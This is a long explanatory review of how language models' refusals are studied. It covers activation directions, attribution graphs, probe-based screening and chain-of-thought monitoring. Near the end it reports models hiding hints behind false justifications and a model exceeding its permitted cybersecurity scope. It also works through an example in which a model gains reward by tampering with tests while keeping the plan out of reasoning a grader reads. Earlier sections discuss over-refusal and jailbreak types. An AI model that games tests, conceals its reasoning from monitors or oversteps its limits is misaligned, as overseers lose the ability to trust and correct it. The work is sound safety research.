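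The comparison was not entirely equal. The team added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, because it had almost no effect when added only to the request. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise ignored it and answered the original request.

#### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Separating judged harm from refusal helps an inspector diagnose over-refusal. Llama-3 refused, for example, to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment. If such a request has a low harm score at the end of the instruction, the fault probably arises later, between the harm judgement and the response. If the score is high, the harm judgement itself may be wrong.

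Both faults seem to occur. Zhao and colleagues found that 100% of the over-refused XSTest prompts had harmless readings in Llama-2, 91.6% in Qwen2 and 78.5% in Llama-3. The Python reply came from a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, so the more likely explanation is that the model refused a request it had represented as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues' harmless examples included XSTest prompts that the models had answered, many of which contain alarming words. The harm score behind this diagnosis may therefore, like a probe, reflect people's labels for such prompts rather than the model's own judgement. The reply-inversion test reduces this worry, since moving along the harm direction changed the model's stated judgement, but it doesn't prove that the score is right for each over-refused prompt.

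The results from Gemma also do not fit this account neatly. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last template token, refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones, yet Joad and colleagues found that the shift accompanying over-refusal was nearly perpendicular to the main refusal direction. The studies used different models and exact tokens. They also measured different things, since a request can move closer to the refused group even if most of its movement is in other directions.

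#### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its score is positive. It needs about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it uses activations that the model computes anyway. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The tests used requests that each model had handled wrongly. The table shows the percentage that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first and Llama Guard 3 second.

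| Requests | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak by added nonsense text | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak by role-play template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

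Latent Guard did better in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. Many requests that a model failed to refuse therefore still registered as harmful at the end of the instruction. But in Qwen2, nearly half of the plainly worded harmful requests that the model accepted registered as harmless, so a model can also fail by misjudging a request, not only by failing to act on a correct judgement. Persuasive wording also sometimes lowered the harm score.

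When the team trained a model on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, it began to comply with new harmful requests, but its harm score barely changed. An inspector could therefore still use the score to tell whether the model judged a request harmful after it had stopped refusing, at least after this narrow kind of training.

Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, the versions based on Qwen2 and Llama-3 caught only about a third of unsafe inputs, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The version based on Llama-2 caught 72.7% but classified only 35.3% of safe inputs correctly. The Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of the sexual content in a dataset from OpenAI. Adding a small number of examples from that category, such as 50, raised this to 94.1%. The results for that dataset cover only unsafe categories, so they don't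 show whether false alarms also increased.

#### Harm in several directions

The poor results on new data make sense if "harm" is not one direction. When Zhao and colleagues computed directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Joad and colleagues also found high similarities between safety refusals. The large differences in their study were mostly between safety refusals and refusals for other reasons.

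The directions for different harm categories also had different effects, so a single harm score can miss distinctions that the model makes. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence made Qwen2 label every request from that category harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did this for 32% of the same requests, and subtracting the average direction across categories did it for 52%.

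Moral considerations other than harm may have little influence on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. The swapped parts came from a three-dimensional space that reflected broader moral content than harm alone. As the swaps covered more of this space, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level produced by a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral space. However, the causal test used only 42 pairs of requests, and in a similar check Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content.

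### What the prompts and the layer build in

A direction reflects every consistent difference between the two groups of prompts, including differences unrelated to harm. In the two-number example, suppose the first number measured danger and the second measured whether the prompt was phrased as a command. The difference of (3, 4) would then give more weight to phrasing than to danger. A harmless command with activations (2, 4) would have the same danger value as the average harmless prompt, but it would score 4.4 and fall on the harmful side of the midpoint.

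Real datasets can cause the same problem. Foo and Lee's refusal direction had a much smaller effect after they replaced their template-based harmless prompts with naturally worded ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the common practice of contrasting AdvBench with Alpaca, using 450 prompts from each. AdvBench's blunt harmful instructions differ from Alpaca's everyday tasks in subject as well as in harm. XSTest's matched pairs would remove more of these differences.

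Researchers can also leave a subject out of the examples used to compute a direction, then test whether the direction still applies to that subject. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) excludes prompts about suicide and self-harm when computing its refusal direction, then tests whether the direction predicts refusals when users disclose suicidal thoughts. If the examples had included such prompts, the direction could have predicted these refusals just by detecting the topic.

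The choice of layer also matters. Arditi and colleagues picked the candidate direction with the strongest effect on refusal, which favours layers that influence the model's response over earlier ones that may only represent harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* fixes its layers in advance, at about 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. In the multilingual model of *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, but the change that accompanied refusal was about 37 times larger at layer 18 than at layer 4. An inspector would therefore learn different things from directions taken at layers 9 and 18, even if both came from the same prompts.

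The choice of token affects how to interpret similarities between directions. At the last token before the answer, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in four models varied mainly along about 9 to 15 dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.4 or more by chance. In the full space of Olmo 3's activations, the chance level is about 0.01. A similarity of 0.4 could therefore be strong evidence of a connection in the full space but no evidence within those 9 to 15 dimensions.

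### Which properties the readouts have

None of these readouts is explicit, because researchers compute and name them after training. The table compares them on the other four properties.

| Readout | Decodable | Causally used | Complete | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single refusal direction | Yes, for refusal of familiar kinds of request | Yes | No; other directions can also produce refusal | No |
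| Refusal cone | Tested by intervention, not as a predictor | Yes under intervention; its role in ordinary refusals is uncertain | Not established | No |
| Directions and features for kinds of refusal | Partly; they differ between kinds of request | Yes; they affect both refusal and the reason given | No; many refusals of vague or impossible requests did not depend on the safety direction | Partly, but the labels of features vary with the examples |
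| Harm direction | Yes, for judged harm in familiar categories | Yes in the reply-inversion test | No; models also refuse requests that score as harmless | Only as far as the category of harm |

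## Explaining one refusal and screening many requests from activations

An inspector can at best learn the category of harm from a harm direction, and can't learn the reason for a refusal from a refusal direction. To find the reason for a particular refusal, researchers have to trace the computation from the words of the request to the first word of the answer. This can take hours for a single prompt, which is too slow for a company that has to check every conversation as it happens. Probes can check every conversation with little compute, but they output only a score.

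### Features and attribution graphs

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own. Knowing that a neuron fired during a refusal therefore reveals little about why the model refused.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the neurons with features. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The training penalised the transcoder for using many features at once, so it learned to use only a few for each token. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages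 in which it is most active.

The sparse autoencoders in Joad and colleagues' study of 11 kinds of refusal also produce features, but the researchers read them only at the position where the model is about to respond. Those features don't show how the model reached that point from the words of the request. A transcoder imitates the model's computation, so researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

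They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which covers one output token for one prompt. Each arrow has a weight:

weight = activation of the source feature × strength of the connection

A feature's input is the sum of the weights of the arrows that reach it, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. In an invented example, a "harmful request" feature receives 3 × 2 = 6 from a feature for toxic gas, 1 × 1 = 1 from a feature for instructions and 2 × (−1) = −2 from a feature for fiction. Its input is 5, and the toxic gas feature contributed most.

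This addition is exact only because the researchers simplify the model. They copy its attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each attention head reads from, and treat them as fixed. They also add error nodes, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output.

### How Claude refused to write an advertisement

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses because mixing the two produces toxic chloramine gas. It will write an advertisement for either product alone, so a rule that matched either word could not explain the refusal.

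Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the team traced the computation back from the word "I". In simplified form, the graph has four steps:

1. **Words.** Features for "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia" become active, along with features that respond to the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant.
2. **Danger.** These lead to features that respond to text about the dangers of mixing bleach, ammonia and similar household products.
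3. **Harmful request.** The danger features help to activate features that respond to many kinds of harmful request from a user.
4. **Refusal.** Those activate features for an assistant refusing, which in turn activate features that make "I" a likely first word.

In a side branch of the graph, some features lead to a warning for the user, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. The team suspects that Claude's later training reinforced a standard apology so strongly that it displaced an appropriate warning.

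To test the graph, the team suppressed groups of features in the original model and read the new replies. They had chosen and named the groups beforehand.

| Features suppressed | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complies, but adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant format | Immediately warns the user not to mix the two |

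The second result is the most informative because it suggests that having information about a danger and classing a request as harmful are separate steps. Without the harmful-request features, Claude still had the information that the mixture was dangerous, but used it in its text instead of refusing. The graph also shows what about the request led to the refusal, and changing that step changed the outcome, so in this case the graph comes close to an explanatory readout.

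However, the interventions were strong. The team set the features to about −2 or −3 times their normal values, rather than to zero. Transcoder features are never negative in ordinary use, so this put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. This could make a group of features look more important than it normally is.

#### Features that recur across refusals

Each graph covers only one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also computed graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal involves more than one direction.

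Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned about many kinds of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning then connected them to refusal. Their evidence is that features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, feed into the general harmful-request features. The particular ones respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features. If they are right, small changes to the weights could be enough to teach refusal, as in the DPO experiments on toxicity. But the team did not compare Claude before and after preference optimisation, so the graphs can't show which stage of fine-tuning made the connections.

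Claude declines other questions through a different mechanism. When the team asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Claude apologised and said that it could find no record of him. Features for being unable to answer are active by default in any conversation with the assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. This suppression lets Claude answer about Michael Jordan, the basketball player. The apology about Batkin therefore depends on the absence of this suppression as well as on the default features, and an inspector who looked only for a harm feature would not find its cause.

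### What an attribution graph leaves unexplained

The graph leaves part of the bleach refusal unexplained. No single percentage measures how much, but tests of the transcoders give some indication. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy of the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with its transcoder. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80% confident.

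Two more scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61, so 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started in error nodes. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features, was 0.80.

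Those scores describe full graphs, which are too large to read. The team prunes them by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. In another example, a 236-node graph had a completeness of 0.87, and a 55-node graph of the same prompt had 0.70. Researchers then group similar features by hand, which loses more detail. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

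Because the method treats attention patterns as fixed, a graph can show that information about ammonia reached the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head moved it there. A graph can also be wrong about the original model. Based on the graph for Michael Batkin, activating the features for unknown names should make Claude decline to answer, but Claude did not decline when they were activated on the Michael Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues report that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

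The examples are also selected. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and it did not work on prompts longer than about 100 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating its readiness for safety audits because it has a significant chance of missing the computation that matters. An audit with these graphs that finds nothing wrong is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

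### Newer work on tracing refusals

Computing a graph is now fast for models of moderate size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Interpreting the graph takes much longer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate one to two hours to get the overall picture when the method works, and more for follow-up experiments. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping the features automatically, which would reduce the manual work.

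Attribution graphs include only active features, so they are especially poor at explaining why a model did *not* refuse a harmful request. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026) addresses this by looking for features that should be active on a harmful prompt but are not. It scores each feature on how well the prompt matches what the feature detects, how strongly the rest of the model suppresses it, and how much it matters for safety. An inspector could use these scores to tell whether a model lacks a feature for a danger or has one but suppresses it.

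Inactive features also make it harder to test what caused a refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues removed features from open models such as Gemma 2 2B in repeated rounds. According to *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, this revealed dormant "hydra" features. If these take over when other features are removed, a feature may have contributed to a refusal even if the model still refuses without it.

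*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026) measured how many of a model's components are needed to steer it with a refusal direction. Between 28% and 48% of the upstream components were enough for 88% to 101% of the effect. The paper calls this sparse, but that is still a lot of components for a person to follow. The result also concerns refusals under steering, and ordinary refusals may use different components.

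### A probe that scores every exchange

Anthropic has to screen far more conversations than anyone could trace. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks Claude's exchanges (the user's request together with Claude's answer so far) for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the title is a written policy on which content is allowed.

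Earlier versions of the system used separate language models to read each conversation, which added substantially to the cost of running Claude. The new version starts with a linear probe on activations that Claude computes anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

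At token *t*, the probe computes

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

where *a*ₜ is a list of the activations from all of Claude's layers joined end to end, and training sets the numbers *w* and *b*. The function σ, which also appears in the DPO loss, turns *z*ₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Reading every layer worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to look for weaknesses, roughly 1.4% obtained a harmful answer that the probe failed to flag, and probes on fewer layers missed more.

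#### Smoothing the scores

A score at a single token is unreliable because one unusual word can produce a spike. During training, the team therefore averaged *z* over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose *z* is 8 at one token and −2 at the other 15. The spike alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.4, which gives about 20%. If *z* is 2 at all 16 tokens, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%, so consistent evidence counts for more than an isolated spike. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

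In live use, the system replaces this with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running average and requires storing only one number between tokens. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gave the new score and the running average equal weight. It also found that averaging over an entire prompt worked worse, because a short dangerous passage may barely change the average of a long text.

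The labels cause another difficulty, because each training exchange has only one but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one moves on to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards 50% on harmless text. The team instead weighted each position in proportion to e raised to its smoothed score. If one position in the opening scores −3 and one in the weapons passage scores 2, the first gets 0.7% of their combined weight and the second gets 99.3%. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any position that the probe wrongly scores as dangerous.

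#### Adding a larger classifier

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so the team can set the probe's threshold low.

They tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. The complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe had passed on.

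The table compares it with three earlier designs. A method counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Refusal rate on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
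| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The team's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the last system with the one that used the most compute. The probe accounts for about an eightfold reduction. The rest came from newer models, more efficient software and checking in two stages. Compared with the original pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

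Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first such system. But the two designs just before the probe refused fewer requests, so the probe reduced the compute needed for screening but did not lower the refusal rate. By itself, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The vulnerability rates are based on one case in about 198,000 queries for the final system and two in 226,000 for the single-exchange classifier, which are too few to show that the final system is more robust.

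#### Different errors from the probe and the classifier

The team also compared how the detectors ranked the 7,000 test exchanges from least to most harmful. The rankings of two external classifiers agreed more closely than those of the probe and the external classifier. Combining the probe with the classifier caught more harmful exchanges than either did alone, and improved results more than combining two external classifiers. The team chose the best mixture using the test exchanges, which inflates the result, although weighting the two equally did nearly as well.

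Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe uses signals that the external classifiers don't. These might include Claude's own assessment of the request, but the lower agreement doesn't establish that. The probe also differs from the classifiers in being linear and in reading a different model's activations, and either difference could lead to different errors.

### Whose judgement the probe reports

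The probe learns indirectly from the written policy what counts as harmful. For Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' study, Claude models followed a constitution to write about 70,000 training prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The later system used the same kind of synthetic data for a wider range of weapons. The team trained a large classifier on this data, then trained the probe to reproduce the classifier's scores. Training the probe directly on the original labels worked about as well. Either way, a high score means that the exchange resembles content the policy forbids.

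This can differ from what Claude's own refusal depends on. A request for a scam email should get a low score because it has nothing to do with weapons, even if Claude refuses it. The constitution for the earlier probes restricted teaching the model a new cipher, which is not harmful in itself, so a probe trained on it should flag such a request whether or not Claude represents the request as harmful.

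If Anthropic removed the rule about ciphers and retrained the probe, the probe's scores would change but Claude's parameters and refusals would stay the same. The probe therefore isn't a record of Claude's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report no counterpart to the reply-inversion test in the Latent Guard study, and screening doesn't require one, because the probe only has to detect forbidden content.

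Differences between the probe's output and the model's judgement can help with screening. A probe that perfectly matched Claude's judgement would miss every harmful request that Claude misjudged, and a second check is meant partly to catch those requests.

Developers could use screening to choose which exchanges to trace. At the rates from December 2025, the system would flag about 500 exchanges in a million. A team could spend an hour or two tracing each one, but if it succeeded as often as Lindsey and colleagues did, only about 125 of the graphs would be useful. The number would probably be lower, since many flagged exchanges would be longer than 100 tokens. The graphs would also show why Claude began its answer as it did, not why the probe flagged the exchange.

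## Safety reasoning written out before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is in ordinary sentences, so an inspector can read it without training a probe or drawing a graph. Reading it would be enough to find out why a model refused the Python question if the text contained the model's safety judgement and the reason that actually decided the answer.

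### Why the refusal itself is weak evidence

A refusal often gives a reason too, but usually after the model has started refusing. Once it has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", a reason for refusing is the likely continuation, whatever made the apology likely. The stated reason can't have caused the apology that came before it. It may still describe the cause if the model draws on the same internal information for both, but training doesn't require it to. In the study of 11 kinds of refusal, steering along a different direction was enough to change the stated reason. A stock apology without a reason is even less informative, since models can use the same words after different internal judgements.

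Reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer with that reasoning in its input. The reasoning may therefore cause a refusal, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

### Training a model to reason about a written policy

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI wrote in the system card for its o3 model that reasoning lets such models follow specific policies and better resist attempts to bypass safety rules.

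Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, describe the general recipe. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the final answer. Training has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learns from examples in which *z* assesses the intent behind the prompt against the policy and *y* is a safe answer. The loss is −log π(*z*, *y* | *x*), so the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer.
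2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own reasoning and answers, and receives a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for answers that comply with the policy.

The reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning, *z*. Two models that give the same answers get the same reward, even if one cites the relevant rule in its reasoning and the other writes something irrelevant. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't determine the reasoning, much as DPO doesn't determine the internal computation. The imitation stage does train the reasoning, but a model can learn the wording of policy analysis without relying on it, as other models learned stock apologies.

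Later projects made the imitation stage practical for small open models. STAR-1, a public dataset, has 1,000 harmful prompts with policy-based reasoning and 915 harmless ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on STAR-1 cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 0.6% on the direct requests of StrongREJECT, but only from 44.4% to 18.4% on the jailbreaks of WildJailbreak.

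### When the model writes down the danger and answers anyway

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined where this kind of reasoning fails. They read 30 responses to harmful requests from each of two versions of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one before and one after training on STAR-1. Every response began by restating the request, and the next sentence usually indicated whether the answer would be safe. Answers tended to be safe after a sentence like "Hmm, this is concerning" and harmful after one that began planning a reply. They call this the key sentence, and found one in 86.7% of the original model's responses and in all of the trained model's.

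They then took 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had succeeded against the trained model. Given only the restatement, the same model judged the original request unsafe 80.4% of the time, so it had often written down enough to recognise the danger and still given a harmful answer. The figure is limited evidence of good judgement, because every case was a successful attack and a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored only 59.9%.

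Zhou and colleagues tried to make the model rely more on its restatement. During part of the training, they hid the user's request and required the model to produce the key sentence from the restatement alone. They also trained two small classifiers, discarded after training, to predict from the model's activations whether the request was safe. This encourages the model to represent the request's safety more clearly. Across six safety tests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.2% with ordinary training on STAR-1 to 16.3%. But the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered also fell, from 82.6% to 78.2%.

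### SInternal: training a model to check its own answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on safe answers may learn to produce them without being able to tell whether an answer is safe. To test this, they gave models a policy, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer complied. They scored each model's verdicts with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms.

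Before safety training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 at checking answers, where random guessing would score 60.4. After training on STAR-1 it scored 53.9, although it gave far fewer harmful answers. The two smaller models also got worse at checking answers after the same training. An inspector therefore can't count on a safety-trained model to assess answers correctly when asked. The models may still have had an internal judgement of harm, because training on a narrow set of refusals could have made them worse at following an unusual instruction about someone else's answer.

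Their method, SInternal, trains only this checking task:

1. The model writes eight answers to each training prompt, some of them unsafe.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, compares the answers with the policy, writes a critique of each, and ends with a fixed sentence declaring the response safe or unsafe.
3. For each harmful prompt that drew both safe and unsafe answers, the team keeps one of each. With the harmless prompts, this gives about 6,000 examples.
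4. The model learns to write the critique and verdict when given the policy, the prompt and its own answer.

The examples never train the model to refuse, yet it gave fewer harmful answers after training on them. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. The first three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered in full. Fortress and WildJailbreak contain disguised harmful requests, and H-CoT is an attack that supplies the model with reasoning in favour of complying.

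| Training | Fortress | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 44.4% | 100% | 95.6% |
| STAR-1 | 28.2% | 18.4% | 100% | 94.0% |
| SInternal | 19.2% | 6.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12.2% | 4.4% | 96% | 99.2% |
| STAR-1, then reinforcement learning | 7.8% | 3.6% | 98% | 96.0% |
| SInternal, then reinforcement learning | 5.2% | 0.4% | 62% | 99.2% |

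SInternal's training data included 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, so Fortress is the better test of unfamiliar attacks. Reinforcement learning alone did better than SInternal alone on both tests. SInternal helped most clearly when combined with reinforcement learning, especially against H-CoT, though that attack still succeeded more than half the time.

The critique seems to matter more than the verdict for unfamiliar attacks. Removing only the critiques from the training examples raised the attack success rate on Fortress from 19.2% to 46.8%. Removing only the verdicts left that rate almost unchanged at 18.8%, but raised the rate on StrongREJECT from 0.6% to 7.3%. Training each model on its own answers also helped, as two models became somewhat easier to attack when they were trained on each other's examples.

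SInternal raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score for checking answers to 89.3. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied both the training critiques and the correct labels for this test, under the same policy, so the score partly measures how well the model learned to agree with Claude. As with a probe trained on human labels, agreement with an outside judge doesn't show that the model's verdict controls its own answers.

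### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what decided the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what the model does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability more broadly, as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor may use the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

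A model's written reasoning can help a monitor detect harmful behaviour without explaining that behaviour. For example, if a model always wrote unusually short reasoning before helping with a harmful request, a monitor could learn to catch every case by flagging short reasoning, although the text would not explain why the model helped.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluation, scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of acceptable cases it passes). A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the acceptable ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI found that models that reason longer tend to be easier to monitor.

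#### Tests with hints

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes the best-known test of faithfulness. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

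These figures may overstate how unfaithful the reasoning was. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The questions also weren't about safety, so the percentages don't apply directly to refusals. An inspector could still use the same method on refusals by adding a feature that makes a model refuse a request, then checking whether the reasoning mentions that feature.

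#### Tests on safety violations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permitted scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs. The model often recognised the limits of the task in its written reasoning but went beyond them anyway. The jailbreaks in the *SafeKey* study showed a similar mismatch between written judgement and action. Violations fell substantially when the researchers stated the limits more explicitly.

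Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor miss more violations. According to Exame, AISI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to accept the action, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. The two models also come from the same family and could share blind spots. Other tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found cases where the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

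### Why graders should not see the reasoning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. In The Indian Express' paraphrase (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*), one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can work honestly, which succeeds 60% of the time, or cheat by tampering with the tests, which always succeeds. A grader gives one point for passing. If the grader can read the model's reasoning, it also subtracts two points for any stated plan to cheat.

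| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Average reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | −1 | 1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

When the grader has access to a model's reasoning, the model earns the most reward by cheating and leaving the plan out of that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't remove the reward for cheating, but it removes the extra reward for concealing the plan, so a monitor has a better chance of finding it. The developer can then fix the tests or penalise the tampering itself. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments.

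If a grader rewarded safety reasoning that cites the policy, a model could learn to cite it in every answer, and the citation would no longer show how the model reached its decision.

OpenAI has not always kept to this practice. It disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

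Models can also be trained for monitorability without a grader that looks for misconduct. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is more informative about the model's own output. The reward needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative. In models without this change, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. The reward doesn't guarantee an explanation, because reasoning consisting only of "I will refuse" would be highly informative about the answer but give no reason for it.

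### Falling monitorability

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) treats that difficulty as reassuring, since a model that can't easily change what it writes in its reasoning can't easily hide anything there.

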